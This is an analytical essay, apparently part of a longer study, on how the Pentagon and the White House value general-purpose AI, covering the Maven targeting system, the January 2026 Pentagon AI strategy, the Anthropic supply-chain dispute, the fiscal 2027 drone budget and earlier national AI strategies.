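By 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources. CSIS's account and the Pentagon's public demonstrations suggest that a strike now goes roughly as follows.

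| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Choose which data to display |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Confirm or reject the label |
| Plan | Ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Compare the options and choose one |
| Strike | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve and order the strike |
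| Assess | Shows the target afterwards and stores damage reports | Judge whether the strike worked |

On paper, then, people make every important decision, but they may have little time to think about each one. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and less if two people had to look at every target. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse, but its evidence is about speed.

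### The directive of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so it is much harder to cancel than an experiment. Feinberg wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of the plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the services and with allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). He also moved management of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, to the Chief Digital and AI Office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office.

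The Pentagon's first contract with Palantir for Maven, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and for fiscal 2027 it requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing battles. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps has been widening access since October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

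Probasco, a former naval officer, saw the directive mainly as a signal to the services to start training people and maintaining the system properly. She worried that it might also spoil what made Maven popular, because the system had grown quickly with very little structure. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that sharing intelligence and commanding forces are "fundamentally different things", and worried that a programme of record could drift from the first to the second, with less human review of targets. Outsiders will find it hard to tell if that happens. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm in November who runs the Maven programme.

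### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Officials' main evidence for Maven is Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told an intelligence conference that the Army's artillery school teaches that a fire-support cell can handle 13 to 14 targets a day. He said the rate in Epic Fury was "more than 1,000 a day", then gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reported the remarks, and Stanley repeated that total in September.

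Over 38 days, 13,000 targets is about 340 a day, a third of what Stanley had just claimed. The higher rate fits the first 24 hours, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, but that leaves an average of only about 320 a day for the other 37 days.

Stanley's comparison also favors the software, because it compares one cell with an entire campaign. About 25 cells working at the artillery school's rate would get through 340 targets a day without Maven. Measuring what Maven added would require knowing how many targets the same forces could have hit with the older tools, which the Pentagon has not published. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the pace of the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI", although her reporting confirms that Central Command was using Maven.

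Some claims are higher still. Hvylya, drawing on an excerpt from Manson's book in *WIRED*, cites NGA officials as saying that computer vision raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. The last figure can only be a theoretical capacity, since US forces came nowhere near it in Iran. At some point the number of missiles, aircraft and worthwhile targets limits a campaign more than the speed of its software.

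None of these figures measures how often the targets were the right ones. Accuracy became an urgent question after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. Defense One (2026) said the strike had deepened questions about the military's use of AI. If the school was on the target list, the strike would count as a success in a tally of targets.

### Language models inside Maven

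Maven now uses large language models as well as detectors. Palantir connects it to the models through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and CSIS has used unpublished company documents to describe several of the resulting tools. One lets staff upload and analyse documents, another lets them set up interactive assistants that draw on military data, and a third lets people with no programming skills build new functions. A language model also helps with the slow legal work of deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

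Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible responses. Analysts can also use them to look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. For example, a detector might report 40 trucks on 40 different days, and a language model could help an analyst see that they keep returning to the same depot. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

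When the war with Iran began, the model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* According to The Decoder, the *Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It is unclear which part of Maven did each task. The coordinates more plausibly came from sensors and detectors, while summarising reports and ranking targets are natural tasks for a language model. As of early March, the Pentagon had not explained how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

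Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes", and when Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, so his comparison is not neutral, but his remarks confirm that general-purpose models still run inside Maven. Removing Claude from the rest of the department took longer. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, put the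 delay at about two months, because so many systems contained it.

### A better component or a broader interest?

The simplest interpretation is that language models are a better component of the same system. Officials still describe their benefit in targets per day. Palantir says that its software works with many models, and the Pentagon replaced one model in Maven with others within months. On this view, leaders who put a frontier model into Maven value general AI no more than the buyers of GAMECHANGER did when they used a language model to search policy documents.

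Maven's recent growth is weak evidence of an interest in general AI. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that Stanley said Maven now handles data on logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets. Stanley told another audience in September that the military was already "really good" at tactical uses, and that his job had shifted to preparing supplies for wars of 90, 120 or 180 days. This work is much broader than finding trucks, but most of it may depend on Palantir's ability to combine databases. For example, a commander doesn't need a frontier model to see how many missiles are left in a warehouse.

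The way the Pentagon buys models is more revealing. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because it might fall behind the frontier, where the leader changes every month or even every week. A buyer who wanted only faster targeting could keep any model that did the job for years, as armies do with radios. Michael wants access to whichever model is most capable, before anyone knows exactly what staff will do with it. The insistence on "all lawful purposes" fits this, since a buyer with one task in mind could have accepted limits that didn't affect that task. But generals and ministers might insist on the same terms for any product, because they dislike letting a contractor decide what they may do in a war.

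Maven's leaders therefore seem to value generality because they want one model that can help with many military tasks, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The programme doesn't depend on AI making the American economy more inventive, or on anyone reaching AGI. But we can't infer from Maven that the Pentagon's leaders are indifferent to those things. They would want a good targeting system whatever they believed about the future of AI, and a targeting programme is unlikely to reveal their views on economic policy.

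## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and the money behind it

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo ordering commanders and senior officials to build an "AI-first" fighting force. He clearly wants frontier models, but he justifies them almost entirely by what they will do for the armed forces, even though a department-wide strategy gives leaders more room than a targeting programme does to explain why they want AI. The biggest increase in the next budget request is for drones.

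### Seven projects

The strategy centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single leader, who had six months to deliver a first version to users. Hegseth described most of the projects in one sentence each, so the last column of the table is inferred from the work involved.

| Project | Purpose | Kind of system it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technologists try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Mostly narrow |
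| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | General-purpose for planning, narrow for detecting targets |
| Ender's Foundry | Better and faster simulations | Both |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" | Probably general-purpose |
| Project Grant | Deterrence moves from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" | Unclear |
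| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get access to leading American models | General-purpose |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work | General-purpose |

Narrow systems could perform most of Swarm Forge's tasks. Each drone in a swarm has to avoid the others, navigate when the enemy jams its satellite signal, and recognise targets. Engineers can train a model for each task that is small enough to run on the drone's own computer, whereas a frontier model needs a data centre. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* suggests that the project might also coordinate defences against missiles and drone swarms at superhuman speed. Those defences would have to react in fractions of a second, which also favours narrow software.

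Agent Network covers a much wider range of work, including campaign planning and the kill chain, which is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Narrow detectors in Maven already handle some of those steps. But planning a campaign involves reading intelligence reports, comparing options and drafting orders, and no developer could train a narrow system to do all of that.

Ender's Foundry takes its name from *Ender's Game*, a novel about children who train for war in simulated battles. Ordinary physics software can simulate a missile, and a narrow model can learn to play an enemy pilot through millions of practice fights. An enemy government that bluffs and negotiates is harder to simulate, and a language model is the obvious candidate for that task.

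Breaking Defense suggests Open Arsenal may be meant to quickly update the "mission data files" that weapons rely on to counter enemy equipment. If US forces captured a new kind of jammer, a narrow model could learn to recognise its signal, but someone would also have to study how it works, then write and test code to get around it. A general-purpose model could help with all of this. Of the seven projects, Open Arsenal best fits the capacity-to-innovate argument, although Hegseth wants it only to produce weapons.

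Project Grant is described too vaguely to classify. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents need general-purpose models, but mainly for paperwork. Agent Network is therefore the only project that clearly brings such a model close to the fighting.

### The newest models within 30 days

Hegseth complained that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told programme managers to insist on standard interfaces, so that other companies can replace a system's components without the main contractor's help.

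The 30-day rule is the memo's best evidence that Hegseth values general capability. Like Michael's wish to keep up with the frontier, it makes sense for a buyer who expects each new model to do things the last one couldn't.

Security approvals could make the deadline hard to meet. Software needs an approval called an authorisation to operate before it can run on a military network. Courtney (2026) found in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. If a company released a leading model every three months and approval took six months, staff would always be about two releases behind. The Army also requires a separate approval before units can use a system in the field.

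Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. Courtney, a naval officer, objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He proposes a standing certificate that every service would accept. Today, if the Air Force certified an AI system to predict faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would still test it from scratch before using it on ship turbines.

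New models can be slow to reach the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. The 30-day rule is about new models, so adding a supplier late doesn't strictly break it, but the delay suggests that deployment still depends on how long approvals and contracts take. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok on the platform are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, while Hegseth promised models "at all classification levels". The Pentagon runs frontier models on classified networks through other systems, such as Maven.

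Most of what people do on GenAI.mil is office work. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. One example, from a person familiar with OpenAI's work, is filling out travel forms. The department is also looking for office uses elsewhere, and in October it announced a trial of AI to manage classified information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The memo behind the trial described the old procedures as a danger to the department's mission.

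Users disagree about how good the platform is. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil couldn't work inside the official's inbox, and other software couldn't connect to the platform. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, but the Pentagon was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them in July, so access may vary.

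Another official had banned staff from bringing in work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The rule forces staff to learn the tool, as the official intended, but it also inflates the usage figures whether or not the work improves. Those figures matter because Hegseth wants future funding for AI projects to depend mainly on usage and effect on missions. He also threatened to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Some of the platform's popularity may therefore reflect pressure from leaders.

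### A race with no finish line

Hegseth's reasons are mostly military. He opens by citing an executive order in which Donald Trump gives human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as reasons to lead in AI. But he then turns to national security, where he wants AI to make American forces "more lethal and efficient", and never returns to economic growth as a goal.

Hegseth doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, although the law that created the AI Futures Steering Committee was only three weeks old. His language also doesn't fit the turning-point argument well. He expects AI to change warfare "over the next decade" and calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future". Someone who expected AGI to settle the contest would want to reach it first, but he describes a continuing race in which the armed forces have to keep updating their software.

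Hegseth also tells the department that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, and he may have meant poor coordination between offices, since the passage is about speed. If he meant it in the research sense, he seems to think of AI as a tool whose mistakes people can live with. That is reasonable for travel forms, but less so for Agent Network, which involves choosing whom to attack. People who expect AGI soon usually fear misaligned systems much more than he seems to, though some would accept the danger to stay ahead of China.

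A broader reading has some support. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University argue that the strategy makes AI "a central pillar of national power" and brings together defence, economic competitiveness and diplomacy. They are right that Hegseth relies heavily on the civilian economy. He lists five American advantages, four of them largely civilian: computing power, innovation in models, entrepreneurs, capital markets, and two decades of data from military and intelligence operations. He plans to draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private investment in AI, and on the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, the White House's programme for AI in science.

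However, Hegseth treats the economy as a supplier to the armed forces, a much narrower view than the capacity-to-innovate argument. He asks what American AI companies can do for the Pentagon and leaves their effect on everyone else to other parts of the government, partly because a defence secretary has no authority over civilian industry.

Hegseth does share Ding and Dafoe's interest in diffusion, at least inside the department. He calls adoption rates "decisive variables" and wants staff to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when the procedures were written, much as factory owners reorganised production around electricity. He therefore seems to value AI as a general technology for the military, a much broader interest than target recognition.

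The memo also has a classified annex of further initiatives, which Hegseth ordered officials to speed up too. These could include work on AGI, or only projects such as secret drones, so his public silence about AGI proves little.

### "Any lawful use" and the break with Anthropic

AI companies usually have a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with their models. Hegseth ordered officials to use models without such limits on lawful military work, and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). Under a clause like this, the supplier cannot forbid any military use of its model that the law allows.

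Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days on 24 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

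The label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could create vulnerabilities, for example to spying or sabotage, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. Hegseth applied it under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court, with opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

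In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

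On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. Meanwhile, the Washington designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

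The administration is divided over Anthropic. In early September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day Emil Michael posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### How much the Pentagon values a frontier model

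The dispute suggests that the Pentagon had come to depend on frontier models. Hegseth's warning about operations failing makes sense only if operations rely on them. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the label in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* on the grounds that Anthropic was a "mission-critical" supplier. Hegseth and Thayer each had a legal or political reason to stress the stakes, so the department's behaviour is better evidence. It banned contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. Anthropic called this a contradiction, but it is also what one would expect of a military that was fighting Iran and couldn't replace the model immediately.

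But Hegseth gave up Claude, one of the best models available and one his staff were using in a war, rather than accept restrictions on using it for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Hegseth evidently cared more about who sets the rules than about having that particular model.

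The Pentagon gave up less by replacing Claude than it might have, because it had substitutes. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. The choice would be stronger evidence of the Pentagon's priorities if only one company had been able to build such a model.

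The ban also conflicts with the memo. Hegseth wants the best models within 30 days of release, but his staff can't use the best one whenever it is Anthropic's. A leader who believed that a lead of a few months in AI would decide the balance of power would find the ban hard to accept. But the same leader might support it if he thought such a powerful technology was too important to leave under a company's control. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon values frontier models in general, but it doesn't show whether its leaders expect AGI.

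### Drones get the most money

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, 42% more than the year before. The request includes $75 billion for drones and technologies to counter them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Most of that money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and other autonomous systems with special operations forces. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, gave a slightly lower figure of $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying forces while the enemy tries to stop it), according to DefenseScoop (2026).

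| Fiscal 2027 request | Amount | Share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and counter-drone technology | $75 billion | 5% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (part of the $75 billion) | about $54 billion | 3.6% |
| AI Arsenal (supercomputers and other computing) | close to $30 billion | 2% |
| Maven and a related battle-management system | $2.3 billion | 0.15% |

The Pentagon asked for about two and a half times as much for drones as for AI computing, and more than 30 times as much as for its best-known targeting software. In mid-2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about 1.5% of what the Pentagon is now requesting for the autonomous warfare group, and is less than the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract alone.

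These figures reflect prices more than priorities, so they support the special-purpose argument less than they seem to. The thousandth drone costs nearly as much as the first, whereas giving a model to another thousand clerks costs only the computing they use. Private investors also pay most of the cost of developing a frontier model, which is why Hegseth is so keen to rely on them. The Pentagon can rent a model for much less than it would cost to build its own, which it cannot do with aircraft carriers.

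The AI Arsenal request is the budget item that best matches Hegseth's interest in general-purpose models. The Pentagon wouldn't need so much computing just to run a few vehicle detectors. It could also use the machines for intelligence analysis, weapons simulation and language models on classified networks. The memo promises substantial spending on all levels of computing, "from datacenters to the edge", where "the edge" means small computers near the fighting.

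### What the budget categories hide

Much of the $54 billion for "autonomy" will buy things that need no AI, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as spending on AI, narrow or general. The group's budget would pay to expand American drone production, train drone operators, supply drone units and defend more bases against drones, according to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets*. A drone that needs a trained operator isn't fully autonomous and may have no machine learning on board.

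Other AI spending isn't labelled as AI in the budget. Courtney describes how the Army develops a targeting aid for a combat vehicle inside the office that manages the vehicle, using the vehicle's contracts and test plan. Such software can easily be counted as part of the vehicle's cost. When Palantir connects a language model to Maven, the Maven budget line doesn't separate spending on the language model from spending on maps, databases and detectors. Contracts with model companies are therefore likely to understate how much the Pentagon uses their products. Classified programmes, presumably including those in the memo's annex, add an unknown amount.

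Much of the money also depends on an unusual procedure. The Pentagon requested $1.15 trillion through the normal yearly process and $350 billion through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Most of the drone group's funding is in the second part, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a bet. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion of the $350 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", a label that could cover anything from a small drone to a supercomputer.

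The request shows what Hegseth's department wanted in April, but Congress decides how much money it receives. The Pentagon's total yearly spending on the use of frontier models, including what it pays through Palantir and other contractors, would better show how much he values general AI.

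## White House strategies from 2021 to 2025

Strategies written in or for the White House between 2021 and 2025 are the best evidence that American leaders value AI because it raises the country's capacity to innovate. A president, unlike a defence secretary, can influence the building of power stations and chip factories and the funding of university chemistry. The strategies come from a commission and two presidents who agree on little else, but they rely on the innovation argument to very different degrees. The most senior, the 2025 National Security Strategy, mentions AI only five times.

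### A commission that looked past weapons

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend ways of using AI for "the national security and defense needs of the United States". Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, and his deputy was Robert Work, who had founded Project Maven. With that mandate, the commission could have written almost entirely about weapons and intelligence.

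NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, opens by saying that AI is "not a single technology breakthrough, like a bat-wing stealth bomber". The commissioners also rejected the comparison with the race to the moon. They thought even electricity was too limited a comparison, but they applied Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields" to AI.

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) divided its recommendations between two goals, which Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* lists as "defending America in the AI era" and "winning the technology competition". The contents page of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) shows that the first half of the report covers warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence and technical staff for the government. Most of that half relies on the special-purpose argument. The second half covers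 talent, research, microchips and patents, and relies mainly on the capacity-to-innovate argument.

The money the commissioners requested was mainly for the second half. They wanted $40 billion to expand AI research and open it to more people, which they called a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. They expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions, and compared the effort to building the interstate highways in the 1950s. The comparison is apt because supporters of the highways argued that they would help the army move around the country, but most of the benefit went to ordinary commerce.

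Every AI system in practical use in 2021 was narrow, so the commissioners were predicting where the technology would go. Their report is therefore better evidence that they believed what they wrote than a similar statement would be today. But some of them had a commercial interest in the prediction. Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business and Safra Catz ran Oracle, and both companies sell products and services that a national AI research programme would need.

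### Biden's memorandum and the frontier model

By October 2024, general-purpose models were in wide use, and Joe Biden's staff wrote policy specifically for them. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". According to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the policy's "fundamental premise" is that advances at the frontier of AI will soon have significant implications for national security.

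Biden's staff explained that generality matters to a security agency because systems built on a "shared, multi-purpose AI capability" might do many jobs better than a separate "individual bespoke" tool for each. When the developer of a shared model improves it, every agency benefits, whether its staff translate intercepted calls or look for flaws in computer code. But in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024), Biden's national security adviser, told an audience of officers that general models cost much more to train and run than "bespoke and narrow tools". He therefore wanted agencies to share computers.

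The memorandum includes orders that only make sense for general AI:

- The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities, and where appropriate to build ones that could run frontier models.
- The AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Its testers were to look for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and for the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models.
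- The Energy Department was to test what models know about nuclear weapons, and the National Security Agency was to test their skill at hacking.
- The National Economic Council had to assess the competitive advantage of the American AI industry, including its chips, capital, skilled workers and electricity.

Biden's staff gave three reasons for wanting to lead in AI. Leading would make possible "applications directly relevant to the national security mission", produce economic growth and help the country avoid "strategic surprise". The first reason is the special-purpose argument, and the second is the capacity-to-innovate argument. The third is compatible with the turning-point argument, but a strategic surprise could be much smaller than a turning point.

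Sullivan considered it his job to prepare for two forecasts. He said that some experts expected AI to build on itself and advance very fast within the decade, while others thought it would soon level off and that applying existing systems would then matter most. He also warned, and Ding would agree, that America could have the best models and still lose if rivals put theirs to use faster.

Sullivan also spoke at length about the wider economy. He wanted to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power to the grid within a few years (a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt). He complained that federal funding for civilian research had fallen that year while China was raising its science budget by 10% a year. Still, most of the memorandum's orders concern how security agencies should buy, test and control AI. Biden clearly valued general models, mainly because one model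 can do so many jobs for those agencies and only secondarily because of the capacity-to-innovate argument.

Donald Trump kept much of the memorandum's policy but not the memorandum itself. On his first day back in office, he revoked the executive order on AI safety that it was meant to implement. In June 2026 he also rescinded Biden's national security framework for AI, but told defence and intelligence agencies to bring in frontier models "without delay", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still tests frontier models. Both administrations have therefore wanted the government to have the most general models, even though they disagree strongly about regulating AI.

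### The AI Action Plan

The capacity-to-innovate argument is clearest in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks, and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed it that July. They promise new materials, chemicals, drugs and sources of energy, and compare the result to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". They argue that the United States should win the AI race because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits".

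An ecosystem in this sense includes the companies, engineers, chips, power plants and customers around a model. Of the plan's 30 sections, 14 are about building up this ecosystem. Four cover construction permits, the electricity grid, chip factories, and the electricians and other workers needed for data centres. Five cover scientific research, data and testing. Another five cover business regulation, freely available models, adoption by industry, workers and manufacturing. Only two sections are about military or intelligence use, with seven recommendations between them.

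Counting sections is a crude measure, because some matter more than others. Three further sections tighten export controls, mostly on chips and the machines that make them, and these have an obvious military purpose. Other sections give the Pentagon small tasks too. But the reasons the three officials gave support the same conclusion as the count. They wrote that AI, "like most general-purpose technologies of the past", will need new infrastructure. "General-purpose technology" is the economists' term that Ding and Dafoe apply to electricity. The officials also identified the main obstacle as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models. The plan's main example of a slow adopter is healthcare, and a government interested only in the best targeting software would have no reason to care how quickly hospitals use AI. The officials wanted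 a "try-first" culture across American industry, and asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare AI adoption in the security establishments of the United States and its rivals.

Even the section on the armed forces mostly treats AI as a general technology. It calls for the Pentagon to list its workflows, automate the most important ones and keep them automated. It also calls for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Such access would resemble the War Industries Board's control of electricity in the First World War, and would be useful to a military that expects to need AI for almost everything.

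The turning-point argument is much harder to find in the plan, which doesn't use the term AGI, an omission that CNAS praised. The plan promises that AI will help American workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it", whereas AGI, by most definitions, could replace many of them. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download and modify, and calls for selling America's "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join its alliance. Someone who expected a small lead in AI to decide the balance of power would hesitate to give models away.

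The plan does hedge, however, by calling for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It also acknowledges that the inner workings of these models are "poorly understood", which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan is therefore compatible with a private belief that AGI is coming, but its recommendations don't depend on that belief, and most would be sensible even if models stopped improving now.

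### How the Genesis Mission is meant to produce discoveries

In November 2025 Trump turned the plan's section on science into a programme. With the order in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he told the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform", which would link the supercomputers of its national laboratories with federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The parts form a loop. A search for a strong magnet that needs no rare-earth metals, for example, might go as follows:

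1. *Collect the data.* Officials bring together decades of measurements from federally funded research, put them into a common format, and add data from simulations.
2. *Train a model.* Engineers use the data to train a scientific foundation model, which learns the general patterns of a field such as materials science and which researchers can then adapt to many problems within it.
3. *Choose candidates.* AI agents propose thousands of alloys. The model predicts how each would behave, and supercomputers simulate the most promising ones in more detail.
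4. *Make and test them.* Robots in a laboratory produce the best few dozen and measure how magnetic they are.
5. *Learn from the results.* The measurements, including those of the failures, go back into the data. Engineers update the model, and the next round starts from better guesses.

Both prediction and robots matter, because their benefits multiply. Suppose that one alloy in 1,000 is good enough, and that a laboratory can test ten a week. If it picks alloys at random, it will need 100 weeks on average to find a good one. If a model can narrow the field so that one candidate in 50 is good, the search takes five weeks, which is 20 times faster. If robots can also test 100 a week, it takes half a week, which is 200 times faster. The Action Plan had already said that predictions "are of little use if scientists cannot also increase the scale of experimentation". Once the laboratory finds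 the alloy, someone still has to manufacture the magnet cheaply.

Kratsios justified the mission by arguing that research is becoming less productive. He told reporters that approvals of new drugs had stagnated or fallen since the 1990s and that "more researchers are needed to achieve the same output", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI-Powered Genesis Mission for Scientific Research*. McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the Energy Department wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Productivity would have to grow by about 7% a year, and Kratsios believes it is currently falling. No other American document makes the capacity-to-innovate argument so literally.

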